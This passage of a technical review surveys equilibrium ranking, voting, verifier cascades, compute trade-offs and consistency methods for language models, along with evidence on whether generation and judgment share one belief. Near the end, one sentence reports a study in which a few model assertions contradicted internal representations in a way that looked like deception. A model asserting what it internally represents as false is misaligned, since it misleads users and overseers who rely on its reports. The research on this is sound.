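Zhang and colleagues include a table comparing the two games, which lists "No guarantee" of convergence for the original and claims convergence to a coarse correlated equilibrium for their own. This is misleading because the original has the same general kind of guarantee for the players' average behaviour. It lacks a guarantee only for the final policies, but equilibrium ranking uses those policies.

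The proof for the Bayesian game is not clearly stronger. Zhang and colleagues state that every update brings each player closer to the other by at least a fixed fraction, but they don't derive this from the update formula. They also describe runs in which the game first settled on one solution and then moved to another, which they interpret as exploring several equilibria.

### Tests on newer models

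Later tests on newer models have mostly failed to reproduce the original gains. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, ran equilibrium ranking on three models of about 7 billion parameters from the Qwen and DeepSeek families and took a majority vote of the three models' answers:

| Test | Generator | Judge | Product | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
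| ARC-Easy | 88.2% | 84.2% | 88.6% | 88.6% |
| ARC-Challenge | 77.0% | 70.7% | 78.0% | 77.5% |
| MMLU | 60.0% | 50.8% | 59.9% | 59.7% |
| GPQA | 18.1% | 9.2% | 16.3% | 16.5% |

The game scored within about half a point of the generator on the first three tests, and the simple product did just as well. The GPQA results are all below the 25% expected from guessing, so they are weak evidence of which method is better. The vote could also hide gains in individual models.

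Nguyen and Tran-Thanh (2025), in *Safety Game*, ran a broader comparison with five models, from Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-OSS-20B. Their tests included HHH, TruthfulQA and SafetyBench, a large multiple-choice safety test. Across these three tests and five models, the game's judge was more accurate than the plain generator in only 5 of 15 cases. It beat both the contrast and the original judge in 2 of 15, compared with 10 of 12 in the 2023 experiments.

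On SafetyBench, Llama-3.1-8B scored 52.5% with the generator and 41.5% with the game. GPT-OSS-20B's judge scored 57.4% alone, but combining it with the weaker generator in the game lowered the score to 42.7%, close to the generator's 42.4%. The game did beat the generator in some exceptions, such as HHH with GPT-OSS-20B, where it scored 66.1% and the generator 43.9%. Even there, the contrast alone did better, at 71.5%.

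A fourth test measured safety by having each method choose among 16 existing responses to a harmful request. With Llama-3.2-1B, ranking by the game's generator picked a compliant response 22% of the time, the lowest rate of any method for that model. Of the 20 combinations of model and test, this was the only one in which a version of equilibrium ranking came first.

Both papers propose rival methods, so their authors had less reason to tune the game carefully. The papers also use different models and some different tests from the original, so they don't strictly refute its results. But they give little reason to expect the gains reported in 2023 from newer models with the default settings.

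Two members of the team behind the Bayesian game have since applied it to medical images. *Wasserstein Equilibrium Decoding for Reliable Medical Visual Question Answering* (Hagen, Müller and colleagues, 2026) uses it with open models of 2 to 8 billion parameters that answer questions about X-rays, scans and tissue samples. The models sampled up to eight different answers per question, often including synonyms such as "liver" and "hepatic region". The usual stopping rule would keep the game going until both players ranked even the synonyms in the same order.

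The new stopping rule measures how much probability must move, and how far in meaning, to turn the generator's distribution into the judge's. Moving 0.3 of the probability between two answers that are 0.05 apart adds 0.015 to the total, while moving it between answers 0.6 apart adds 0.18. The game can therefore stop while the generator and judge still disagree about synonyms. This cut the average number of rounds from 25 to 20 with about the same accuracy.

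On VQA-RAD, a set of radiology questions, the game with the new rule gave these results, as graded by another AI model:

| Model | Most probable answer | Judge alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 33.5% | 35.7% | 37.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 36.5% | 40.9% | 40.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 40.5% | 39.8% | 39.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 40.0% | 40.8% | 42.3% |
| MedGemma-4B | 54.0% | 54.8% | 56.7% |

The game helped all but the largest of the five models. For the 4B Qwen model, the judge alone was slightly better than the game. Across this test and a second one on pathology, the game beat the better of its two starting policies in six of ten cases, by at most 1.5 points.

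This experiment also probably does not reconcile answering with judging. Hagen and colleagues describe the generator's starting score as the probability of the word "correct" after a question, a proposed answer and a query about whether the answer is correct. That score is a judgment of the answer rather than the probability of producing it, so both players start from judgments of the same answers.

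There appears to be no independent replication of the original gains, and no published test of either game on the leading models of 2025 or 2026. One obstacle is that the method needs the probability of each given answer under two prompts, which companies with closed models often don't provide. Another is that these models reason before they answer, so the probability of an answer straight after the question no longer describes how they normally respond.

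## How much accuracy and agreement can be recovered, and at what cost

A gain of 8 points is large if only 10 were available and small if 50 were. To compare gains across tests, one can divide each gain by the most that selection could have achieved:

recovered share = (selected accuracy − pass@1) / (pass@N − pass@1).

The share is 0 if the selected answers are only as accurate as single samples, negative if they are less accurate, and 1 if the method selects a correct answer whenever the pool contains one.

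### A worked case

In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, write 200 solutions to each question and then check each promising one 50 times. They selected the solution with the highest average score. If the leading solutions had nearly equal scores but different answers, the model also compared them in pairs.

On MATH-500, the model answered 85.2% of the problems correctly with one sample and 93.4% with this method. The 200 samples included a correct answer for 99.0% of the problems, so the method recovered (93.4 − 85.2) / (99.0 − 85.2), or 59%, of the possible gain. A plain vote over the same number of samples scored 92.0%, recovering 49%.

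The next table shows the same calculation for all four tests, with accuracy given as the number of correct answers. LiveBench is a collection of recent problems, and its reasoning part consists of logic and spatial puzzles.

| Test | One sample | Vote | Judge | Coverage | Recovered by vote | Recovered by judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (15 questions) | 1 | 4 | 8 | 11 | 30% | 70% |
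| MATH-500 | 426 | 460 | 467 | 495 | 49% | 59% |
| LiveBench Math (200) | 104 | 118 | 135 | 164 | 23% | 52% |
| LiveBench Reasoning (140) | 63 | 75 | 97 | 137 | 16% | 46% |

Judging recovered more than voting on every test. But each score comes from a single run, and one question on AIME changes the share recovered by 10 points. On MATH-500, the lead over voting depended on the pairwise comparisons. Without them, the judge got only 457 problems right.

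When the pool is the full list of options on a multiple-choice test, coverage is 100%, so a perfect selector would answer every question correctly. Equilibrium ranking's gain of roughly 8 points over the generator in 2023 was therefore about 17% of the possible gain.

### Why selection cannot exceed coverage

Since a selection method can't return an answer that is missing from the pool, its accuracy is a product:

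selected accuracy = coverage × chance of picking a correct answer when there is one.

*When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026) calls the second factor conditional selection accuracy and recommends measuring all three quantities separately. In the example above, conditional selection accuracy is 94% on MATH-500 (467 of 495) and 73% on AIME (8 of 11). The recovered share on MATH-500 is much lower than 94% because most of those problems were easy enough for a single sample to solve.

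The generator-validator gap, which measures disagreement between what a model generates and what it accepts, can be confused with the generation-verification gap. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) defines the latter as coverage minus selected accuracy, so it measures correct answers that were generated but not selected.

Coverage can also exaggerate what a model knows. Sixteen random guesses among four options will include the right one at least once 99% of the time. The answer to one LiveBench puzzle is three words, each "yes" or "no", so only eight answers are possible. Coverage of 100% on such puzzles with 200 samples is not evidence of ability, and a low recovered share there may partly reflect lucky guesses that no judge could reasonably be expected to identify.

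Zhang and Li also consider the measure used earlier for reasoning models, which divides the gain by the distance to perfect accuracy. This measure avoids inflated coverage but penalises a method for questions on which every sample was wrong.

### Where correct answers get lost

*Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) divides the failures of a selection method by cause. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote up to 500 programs per task, and a rule called CodeT chose one by how the programs performed on model-written tests. The table shows the percentage of tasks with each outcome:

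| Benchmark | Solved | Rule missed a program the tests could identify | Tests could not identify a correct program | No correct program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 84.1 | 4.4 | 5.4 | 6.1 |
| MBPP+ | 77.5 | 6.7 | 6.5 | 9.3 |
| BigCodeBench | 54.7 | 7.0 | 18.6 | 19.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 26.3 | 7.7 | 8.9 | 57.1 |

On LiveCodeBench, even a perfect selector would have left more than half of the tasks unsolved. On BigCodeBench, correct and incorrect programs often behaved identically on the tests, so better tests would have helped more than a better selection rule.

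*Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (2026), another test on LiveCodeBench, shows how much the quality of the evidence matters. Each pool held five programs. In 339 of 2,888 cases the first program was wrong but another was right, so perfect selection would have added 11.7 points. Choosing by the problem's public tests added 8.1 points, or 69% of that gain, while choosing by generated tests added 2.7 points, or 23%. The public tests classified 93% of individual programs correctly, compared with 53% for the generated tests.

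### Asking the same judge again

If a judge missed errors at random, repeated checks would soon remove them. A judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers would accept 9% of them twice and 0.2% five times. *Odds Law* relied on the assumption that misses are random. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) models what happens when the judge shares the generator's misconceptions.

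In this model, a system returns an answer only if k checks all accept it. Each wrong answer has its own probability α of passing a check, and α is higher for errors that the judge tends to miss. Let p₀ be the share of answers that are correct before any checks, and suppose for now that correct answers always pass. The share of correct answers among those that pass all k checks is then

r_k = p₀ / (p₀ + (1 − p₀) E[α^k]),

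where E[α^k] is an average over the generator's own errors. How much α varies between errors determines the correlation between two verdicts on the same wrong answer:

ρ = Var(α) / (ᾱ (1 − ᾱ)),

where ᾱ is the average of α. If every error is equally hard to spot, ρ is 0. If the judge always catches some errors and never catches the others, ρ is 1.

Han calculates an example in which half of the answers are correct and the average wrong answer has a 30% chance of passing each check:

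| Checks | Correct among accepted, ρ = 0 | Correct among accepted, ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% |

The first check catches the same share of errors in both columns. With ρ = 0.3, later checks catch a smaller share, because the errors that passed earlier checks are disproportionately ones the judge tends to miss. 30% of errors pass the first check, 51% of those pass the second, and 62% of those pass the third. After ten checks, the failure rate is about 3,000 times what the independent model predicts.

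Some errors may pass every time. If a share s of the wrong answers always passes, then no number of checks can raise reliability above

p₀ / (p₀ + (1 − p₀) s).

With half of the answers correct and s = 0.1, this limit is 91%.

These figures come from formulas and simulated data, not from the verdicts of real models. As evidence that the problem is real, Han cites Ken Tsui's 2025 measurements on 14 open models. On average, the models missed 64.5% of their own errors when checking themselves, although they caught the same errors when these came from outside. If all of the missed errors were permanent blind spots, the limit in the example would be only 61%. That is probably too pessimistic for the methods discussed here, because a model that misses an error once may not always miss it. Many of these methods also present the answer in a fresh query, which may be closer to the case where models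 caught the errors.

Anyone with a set of known wrong answers can estimate ρ by running the judge on each one twice. In Han's example, 30% would pass a single check and 15.3% would pass both, which gives ρ = (0.153 − 0.09) / 0.21 = 0.3. Measuring the blind spots takes many more verdicts per answer, because an error that always passes is hard to distinguish from one that passes 97% of the time.

Another problem is that the judge sometimes rejects correct answers, so requiring an answer to pass more checks can lower reliability. Han's calculation assumes that the judge accepts correct answers 67% of the time on average, with the chance varying between answers. Reliability then peaks at 78.7% after five checks and falls to 62.3% after twenty, because few correct answers pass every check. Averaging the verdicts avoids this decline but doesn't correct the judge's systematic errors.

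Shared errors matter just as much in a vote. *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) considers a vote among nine responses drawn at random from a pool with 12 wrong ones. The published results correspond to a pool that also has eight correct responses. The vote is right 20.5% of the time if all the wrong responses give the same answer, and 97.8% if they all differ. Single-sample accuracy is 40% and coverage is 99.9% in both cases, but the recovered share is −33% when the wrong responses agree and 96% when they differ.

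### When the highest score is too high

A score is an estimate, and the highest of many estimates is usually too high. If ten answers are equally good and the judge's scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 10 points, the top score will be about 15 points too high on average. With 100 answers it will be 25 points too high. For H candidates with M measurements each, *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives the order of magnitude as

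σ √(2 log H) / √M,

where σ is the standard deviation of one measurement. Judging each answer four times instead of once therefore halves the excess, whereas reducing the number of candidates has much less effect.

Larger pools become harmful when some wrong answers get especially large overestimates, as in the earlier example where best-of-N peaked at three samples because a tenth of the answers were wrong but convincing. If every score has the same kind of random error, adding candidates tends to help even if the winner is overrated, because a high score is still a sign of a good answer.

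The overestimates can be large. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studied systems that rewrite a prompt repeatedly and keep the version with the best test score. With 16 test questions, the chosen version's real lead over the others was only 1–51% of its measured lead.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) measured the same effect with model judges, using 16 candidate programs per problem. When Qwen3-1.7B judged its own programs, its assessment of the top-scoring ones differed from their actual success rate by 0.588. The gap also depended on the prompt. Changing one word to make a strict prompt lenient moved Llama and Mistral judges from rejecting too many programs to greatly overrating them.

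Zhao and colleagues found that the judge chose correctly more often as the pool of solutions grew, even though it had more wrong solutions to reject and the number of checks per solution stayed the same. They counted only questions that voting got wrong and that had at least one correct solution in the pool. They suggest that larger pools are more likely to contain a well-written correct solution, which is easier to verify.

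One AIME problem shows how a large pool of solutions can help. Of the 200 generated, 124 answered 1 and only one gave the correct answer, 601. The judge accepted the correct solution in 98% of its checks, while no wrong answer scored above 76%. A random subset of 50 solutions would have included the correct one only a quarter of the time.

A larger pool therefore helps if it raises the chance of a convincing correct answer faster than the chance of a convincing wrong one. The risk of accepting a wrong answer is greater if the generator receives the verdicts and can revise its answers until one passes. Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut (2026), in *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops*, propose a stopping rule for this situation. It uses past runs with known outcomes to determine whether the current scores are strong enough evidence to stop, and it keeps the expected share of false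 acceptances below a chosen level. They tested it on simulated data and protein designs, not on answers to questions.

### More answers or more judging

A fair comparison has to charge a method for its judging as well as its answers. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, use the cost

C = S (1 + λV),

where S is the number of solutions, V is the number of written checks per solution, and λ is the length of a check relative to a solution. Voting has V = 0, so its cost is simply S. If checks are twice as long as solutions, checking four solutions 32 times each costs 4 × (1 + 64) = 260, about as much as a vote over 256 solutions.

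They compared voting with judging at equal cost, doubling the budget step by step. Voting was better at low budgets but then levelled off, at about 128 solutions for Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows how many times more compute judging needed to match the best result from voting, and then to exceed it by the stated amount:

| Model | Test | Judge | Compute to match | Compute to exceed | Improvement |
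|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH | Fine-tuned | 8× | 128× | 3.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH | Fine-tuned | 64× | 512× | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MATH | Prompted only | 4× | 64× | 1.7% |
| QwQ-32B (a reasoning model) | AIME 2025 | Prompted only | 4× | 16× | 2.5% |

The rows with a prompted judge are the relevant ones for methods without training. On GPQA Diamond, Llama-3.3-70B needed 256 times as much compute for a 2.5% improvement. That test had 64 questions and the MATH test had 128, so the 70B model's improvement on each amounts to about two questions. Judging was more useful on hard problems. On AIME 2024, a fine-tuned judge almost doubled the accuracy that Llama-3.1-8B achieved by voting, but it used 256 times the compute.

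A compute budget C that is large enough for judging must still be divided between generating solutions and checking them. For the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, the best number of solutions grew as C^0.57 and the best number of checks per solution as C^0.39, so ten times the budget calls for about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many checks of each.

A cheaper form of judging shows all the solutions to the model at once and asks it to pick the best. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, compared this with voting on the same eight samples, using three sizes of Qwen2.5 and 150 questions from each test:

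| Model | Test | Model picks | Vote | Model's pick right when exactly one was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | GSM8K | 71.3% | 79.3% | 12.5% |
| 1.5B | MATH-500 | 46.7% | 58.0% | 9.5% |
| 3B | GSM8K | 84.0% | 89.3% | 21.4% |
| 3B | MATH-500 | 52.0% | 69.3% | 3.6% |
| 7B | GSM8K | 90.7% | 92.7% | 20.0% |
| 7B | MATH-500 | 71.3% | 72.7% | 33.3% |

The last column covers the questions where one of the two methods was right and the other wrong. To beat the vote, the judge would have to be right on more than half of these, and it always fell well short of that. The gap between the two methods narrowed with model size, mainly because the larger model's pick matched the vote more often. At 7B, only five or six questions per test had one method right and the other wrong, too few to tell whether judging had improved. The smallest model judged poorly partly because of position bias, picking the first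 solution about three-quarters of the time.

These results apply to one short query about eight solutions, whereas Zhao and colleagues checked solutions up to 50 times each with a much stronger model. They estimate that the full procedure would generate 130 million tokens per AIME question and cost about $650. Discarding weak solutions early reduces the cost to $200, and using the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash as the judge reduces it to $12.

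Using Flash as the judge costs about as much as a vote over 500 solutions. This method solved 7 of 15 AIME questions and 84 of 140 LiveBench reasoning questions, compared with 3 and 73 for a vote over 1,000 solutions. The larger vote was slightly ahead on the other two tests, with 460 against 456 on MATH-500 and 120 against 119 on LiveBench Math. Judging can therefore be worthwhile where voting has levelled off far below coverage, but a different model did the judging in this comparison.

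Counting only generated tokens also favours the judge, because it leaves out the solutions the judge has to read. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026), a method that checks individual steps with Qwen3-14B used 44,761 output tokens and 71,628 input tokens per problem. The output tokens alone would cover about 8 sampled solutions, and the input and output tokens together would cover 19. The method gives no answer when its checks aren't satisfied. Over three runs, 92 of the 105 answers it gave were correct (88%). A vote that answered only when all eight samples agreed was correct on 29 of 35 (83%). On 35 answers, that difference amounts to fewer than two problems.

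Voting on every question can waste compute. In *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied small models with a five-sample vote, using signals from a single initial answer to decide whether to take the vote. Their rule skipped 45–99% of the votes and cut compute by 36–79%. Choosing perfectly when to vote would have made accuracy 9–74% higher, in relative terms, than voting on every question, with less than a third of the compute.

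### Agreement between generator and judge

These methods are meant to recover agreement as well as accuracy. Equilibrium ranking is designed for one kind of agreement, in which the generator and judge favour the same candidate.

This agreement exists only in the game's tables, for one question and one pool of candidates. The model's weights don't change, so someone who asks for Australia's capital without running the game will still get Sydney 60% of the time. Rewording the question or adding a candidate starts a new game, which may end differently.

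Agreement can rise with model size without such a game. In Mirzaei's tests, the model's pick matched the majority answer on 63% of MATH-500 questions at 1.5B and 84% at 7B. On GSM8K, the rate rose from 80% to 95%.

### Agreement across wordings

A user may also want the same answer however they phrase a question. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on rewordings of factual and mathematical questions. Two automatic checks confirmed that each rewording kept the original meaning, and human annotators agreed with the checks on 92–98% of about 1,250 sampled pairs. The models used no random sampling, so differences between answers came from the wording.

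GPT-3.5 gave conflicting results within 40% of the sets of rewordings on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. On 22% of the questions, its result for the original wording differed from its most common result across all wordings. These figures probably understate how often its answers changed, because the test graded each answer only as correct, incorrect or not attempted, so two different wrong answers counted as the same.

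Voting over wordings instead of samples means taking the most common answer across different wordings of a question. It did not consistently improve accuracy. For GPT-4.1, accuracy went from 38.3% to 38.4% on SimpleQA, 94.0% to 93.6% on GSM8K and 94.4% to 90.9% on MATH-500. Many models did answer at least one rewording correctly after failing on the original, so the vote missed some correct answers.

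Open-ended responses seem less sensitive to wording, at least when measured by similarity of meaning. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared responses from 42 models and found an average similarity of 0.82 between repeated responses to the same prompt and 0.78 between responses to reworded versions of it. But two responses can score as very similar and still disagree about a fact.

### Agreement between related answers

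A model's answers to different questions can also contradict each other. It might answer yes when asked whether a sparrow is a bird and whether birds have feet, but no when asked whether a sparrow has feet. The generator and judge could agree on each of these answers, so equilibrium ranking would not detect the contradiction.

Mitchell, Noh and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference*, developed a method called ConCoRD for this problem. It answers a batch of questions together:

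1. The model proposes one or more answers to each question, with probabilities.
2. A second model estimates whether pairs of answers contradict or imply each other.
3. A solver chooses one answer per question, balancing the first model's probabilities against the contradictions.

In its basic form, the method multiplies together the odds p / (1 − p) of the chosen answers, then multiplies by 1 − q for each violated relation, where q is the second model's confidence in that relation. In one of the paper's examples, the model is asked for the capitals of Afghanistan and Georgia and favours Tbilisi for both. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it gives Tbilisi a probability of 0.6 and Kabul 0.4 on the Afghan question, and Tbilisi 0.9 on the Georgian one. If q is 0.9, choosing Tbilisi twice violates the relation and scores 1.5 × 9 × 0.1 = 1.35, while choosing Kabul and Tbilisi scores 0.67 ×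 9 = 6. The method changes the Afghan answer to Kabul.

Mitchell and colleagues tested this on yes/no questions about 85 entities, such as whether a lion can drink liquids. They measured consistency as the share of relevant logical rules that the answers respected. For accuracy they used F1, which balances missed "yes" answers against false ones:

| Model and method | F1 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
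| Macaw-Large, original answers | 0.831 | 0.835 |
| Macaw-Large, ConCoRD | 0.914 | 0.920 |
| Macaw-Large, ConCoRD with the true rules | 0.862 | 0.934 |
| Macaw-3B, original answers | 0.855 | 0.871 |
| Macaw-3B, ConCoRD | 0.931 | 0.947 |

ConCoRD improved both accuracy and consistency without changing either model's weights. But for the smaller question-answering model, replacing the estimated relations with the true rules made the answers more consistent and less accurate. The second model also contributed knowledge of its own, so reconciling one model with itself explains only part of the gain. The question-answering models were small, and comparable measurements for the models of 2025 and 2026 are hard to find.

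### Changing the model instead

Li and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca-30B on its own answers and verdicts, keeping only those that agreed with each other. This raised consistency between generator and judge from 60% to 93% without labelled data. Unlike equilibrium ranking, the method changes the model's weights, so it needs no extra queries at inference time. The improvement also carried over to writing styles absent from the training data.

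## What the gains say about answering and judging

An improvement in accuracy is also evidence about the model, but what it shows depends on the method. Voting, reranking and frequency correction each use different numbers produced by the model, so a gain from one may be weak evidence about what the others measure.

### What each gain shows

Voting uses only the generator. If the vote on a question settles on the correct answer as samples accumulate, that answer was already the generator's most probable one, and voting only removed the randomness of sampling. A gain from voting over a few samples is weaker evidence that the correct answer was the most probable. Suppose the correct answer has probability 0.40, one wrong answer has 0.42, and answers that never repeat share the remaining 0.18. With ties broken at random, a vote over three samples is right 42.5% of the time, compared with 40%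 for a single sample, but a vote over many samples would settle on the wrong answer.

A reranking gain depends on how the judge scores the generator's own answers. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call this gain the generation-verification gap, a name that other researchers use for coverage minus selected accuracy. They weight each of the model's answers by a function of the judge's score and measure how much average accuracy rises. Let u be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let s be the weight. With averages taken over the generator's answers to one question, the gain is

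E[s u] / E[s] − E[u] = Cov(s, u) / E[s].

In the Australian example, using the judge's scores as weights raises Canberra's share by 0.33, from 0.40 to 0.73. The covariance is positive only if correct answers get higher weights on average than wrong ones. A reranking gain therefore shows that the judge separates right from wrong within the pool. It doesn't show that the judge would detect errors from another source, or that its verdicts are right in absolute terms. For example, a judge that scores Canberra 0.95 and Sydney 0.90 ranks them correctly but accepts both.

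Reranking can raise accuracy even without a separate ability to judge. A judge that favoured texts to which the generator assigns high probability would raise accuracy wherever the generator's most probable answer is right. The evidence for a separate ability is stronger when reranking beats a vote over the same samples.

Frequency correction doesn't ask the model to judge answers. If it improves their ranking, part of the apparent mismatch came from using the generator's raw probability as a measure of correctness. In the 2023 tests of equilibrium ranking, the contrast between "correct" and "incorrect" prompts accounted for slightly more than half of the improvement over the generator. Some of that gain may reflect more than wording, because asking for an incorrect answer also raises the question of correctness.

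Dividing by the answer's probability without the question avoids this complication. But even on the instruction-following test, where that correction improved the ranking most, much of the disagreement between generator and judge remained.

The agreement reached in equilibrium ranking is weaker evidence than any of these gains, because the game rewards agreement even on a wrong answer.

### Is there one belief behind both queries?

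All these gains could mean that the model has a single belief about the answer, which ordinary decoding distorts and better methods uncover. None of the gains establishes this by itself, but other experiments provide evidence about it.

*Inside-Out* offers supporting evidence from the models' internal activity. It defines knowledge of a fact as the share of answer pairs, one correct and one wrong, in which a score ranks the correct answer higher. For about 1,700 questions, the researchers compared the generator's probabilities, the judge's probability of "True" and a probe trained on labelled answers. The probe ranked answers better than either set of probabilities in all three models. Its average relative advantage was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama-3-8B to 57% for Gemma-2-9B.

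For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked a correct answer first even though 1,000 samples had missed it. The models therefore contain information about correctness that neither query fully reveals. But a trained probe can find information that the model doesn't use, so this is not yet evidence of a belief that guides the model's answers.

Another argument starts from a philosophical view that a system has a belief if attributing that belief to it predicts its actions well enough. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this with 500 cases in each of three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they used 16 prompts to ask the model for probabilities, decisions or bets about the same yes/no fact.

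They then summarised each case with one number z between 0 and 1, the model's supposed degree of belief. The probability of choosing a given action follows

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b log(z / (1 − z)),

where a and b depend on the prompt. This formula lets z shift the model towards or away from an action but rules out more erratic behaviour. Smolin and Wilder estimated z from some responses and predicted the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put responses in the right order roughly 80–95% of the time. Adding a second number per case brought no detectable improvement. Weaker models were much less predictable.

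This is good evidence that many of a strong model's judgments and decisions depend on one quantity. However, the experimenters supplied the possibility in every prompt, and the model never had to produce an open answer. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the model uses the same quantity to generate answers as it does to judge them. Smolin and Wilder also found that the inferred belief changed while a model reasoned, so two runs of the same model can end with different beliefs.

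There are also arguments against a single belief. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites four conditions that the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein propose for attributing beliefs to a model: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Roughly, the supposed belief should track the truth, fit with the model's other beliefs, work the same way across subjects and influence what the model does. A reranking gain is evidence of accuracy within one pool but provides little evidence of the other three. The paper also cites evidence that the probabilities models state for claims violate basic axioms of probability.

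Rodriguez and colleagues derived their frequency correction from an imaginary agent with consistent beliefs, but they state that language models have no internally consistent belief about the answers to a question. They add that even if a model had one, the prompts might not elicit it. Both points describe limits of their theory and are not experimental results.

*Cognitive Dissonance* (2023) more directly examines cases in which a model's factual assertions disagree with probes of its internal states. It attributes most of these disagreements to different ways of arriving at a prediction. Only a few looked like deception, where a model represents the truth internally but asserts something else.

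A model's judgment of its own answers may also depend on how it is asked. Song and colleagues had Qwen-1.5-7B judge its answers in several ways, including the probability of "Correct" and written grades from 1 to 10. Scores from different methods were generally weakly correlated. They took only one verdict per answer, so noise could explain some of the disagreement.

These results suggest that the strongest models can plausibly be described as judging a given claim from a single belief. They don't support that description for small models, and they don't show, for any model, that generating and judging draw on the same belief.

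### Evidence that judging is stronger

Davidson and colleagues distinguish three types of gap between generating and verifying, each with a different reason why judging might be easier:

- **Factual:** recognising a name is easier than recalling it. A judge chooses between "true" and "false", while a generator has to produce the whole answer.
- **Computational:** checking a solution can take less work than finding one, as with many puzzles.
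- **Aesthetic:** a reader can recognise great prose without being able to write it. Quality is hard to measure objectively here.

The researchers studied the factual type by teaching invented facts to eight open models, two sizes from each of four families. The training texts were statements such as "A cure for Blue Striped Axzazari is Hoibalbali", with ten paraphrases of each fact. None contained a question or a request for a verdict. During training, they repeatedly tested whether the models could produce the answer, accept it when proposed, and reject a wrong one.

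All eight models learned to verify the facts before they could generate them. The gap usually closed with more training, though it persisted in the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4 Mini. Learning that Hoibalbali cures the invented disease did not make the models more likely to accept it as a cure for malaria, so they were not simply accepting any familiar name.

The researchers then trained the models on about 1,000 unrelated factual sentences. The models' ability to generate the invented answers collapsed, while their ability to verify those answers declined gradually and levelled off well above their ability to generate them. Both while learning a fact and while forgetting it, a model can therefore go through a stage when it recognises the fact but cannot produce it. These experiments added facts to models that had already finished their main training, so it remains an inference that the same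 order holds during initial training.

Davidson and colleagues looked for the same pattern in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3, whose training data they could not control. They asked about S&P 500 closing prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024, assuming that the web covers prices most densely and lottery numbers least. For the most obscure events, the models could neither generate nor verify the answer. With more coverage they could verify it, and with still more they could do both. They reached this last stage earliest for prices and never fully for lottery numbers. More reasoning did not close the gap between generating and verifying.

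Song and colleagues found a less consistent advantage when base models judged their own answers. For each question, a model wrote 128 answers and judged each once, and the researchers kept those with high scores. On maths problems, the smallest models gained nothing with nearly all the judging methods. In a separate comparison of methods, however, Qwen-2-0.5B gained 3.4 percentage points when it scored answers by the probability of "Correct", but less than 1 point with written verdicts or grades.

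Larger models had a higher relative gain, which is the gain on each question divided by the distance to perfect accuracy. When the judge wrote out its reasoning before grading, the relative gain grew steadily with the model's training compute. The absolute gain showed no such trend. One reason is that a larger model is a better judge but also makes errors that are harder to detect. The gain shrank when the researchers kept the judge fixed and made the generator stronger.

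### Evidence that it is not

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, asked each of 14 models to choose the best of several answers, typically four, that it had just generated. The researchers compared the accuracy of the chosen answer with that of a randomly picked one. The tests covered maths, trivia, truthfulness and following instructions.

They conclude that models are not reliably better at choosing than at generating, and count 54 of 56 results in support. The main text and a table caption conflict on the statistical rule, but an appendix clarifies that judging counts as significantly better if its score is higher and p is below 0.05. Only two results meet that standard, both on TriviaQA, where LLaMA-2-70B gained 3.2 points and GPT-3.5 gained 2.1. The table has only 55 results because the researchers did not test GPT-4 on the instruction-following benchmark, so the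 correct count is 53 of 55.

A gain that isn't statistically significant may still be real. For four of the strongest models in the paper, LLaMA-3-70B, its instruction-tuned version, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, choosing beat random picking in 14 of 15 results. If the results were 15 independent coin tosses, a count at least that high would occur about once in 2,000 tries. They aren't fully independent, since the models answered the same questions, but the pattern suggests a small benefit from judging. On the three tests scored in percentages, the gain never exceeded 2.1 points for these models.

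Some failures also had little to do with knowledge. LLaMA-2-7B fell from 37.1% to 20.2% on TriviaQA when it had to choose among candidate answers, the largest drop in the study. In about a quarter of cases, its reply did not identify an answer in the required format, so the researchers gave it the score of its worst candidate.

*The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation* (2024) also found that models were worse at evaluating answers to TriviaQA questions than at answering the questions. But it describes cases of the reverse, in which models correctly judged answers in areas where they lacked competence themselves.

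*The Generative AI Paradox* (West, Lu and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the term, hypothesises that if a model and a person generate equally well, the person will understand substantially better. One test of understanding is choosing the correct answer from a list. The hypothesis is often summarised as models generating better than they judge, but its formal definition compares models with people, so it can hold even when a model judges better than it generates. This would happen if a person and a model both generated correct answers 80% of the time, but the person chose correctly 97% of the time and the model 87%.

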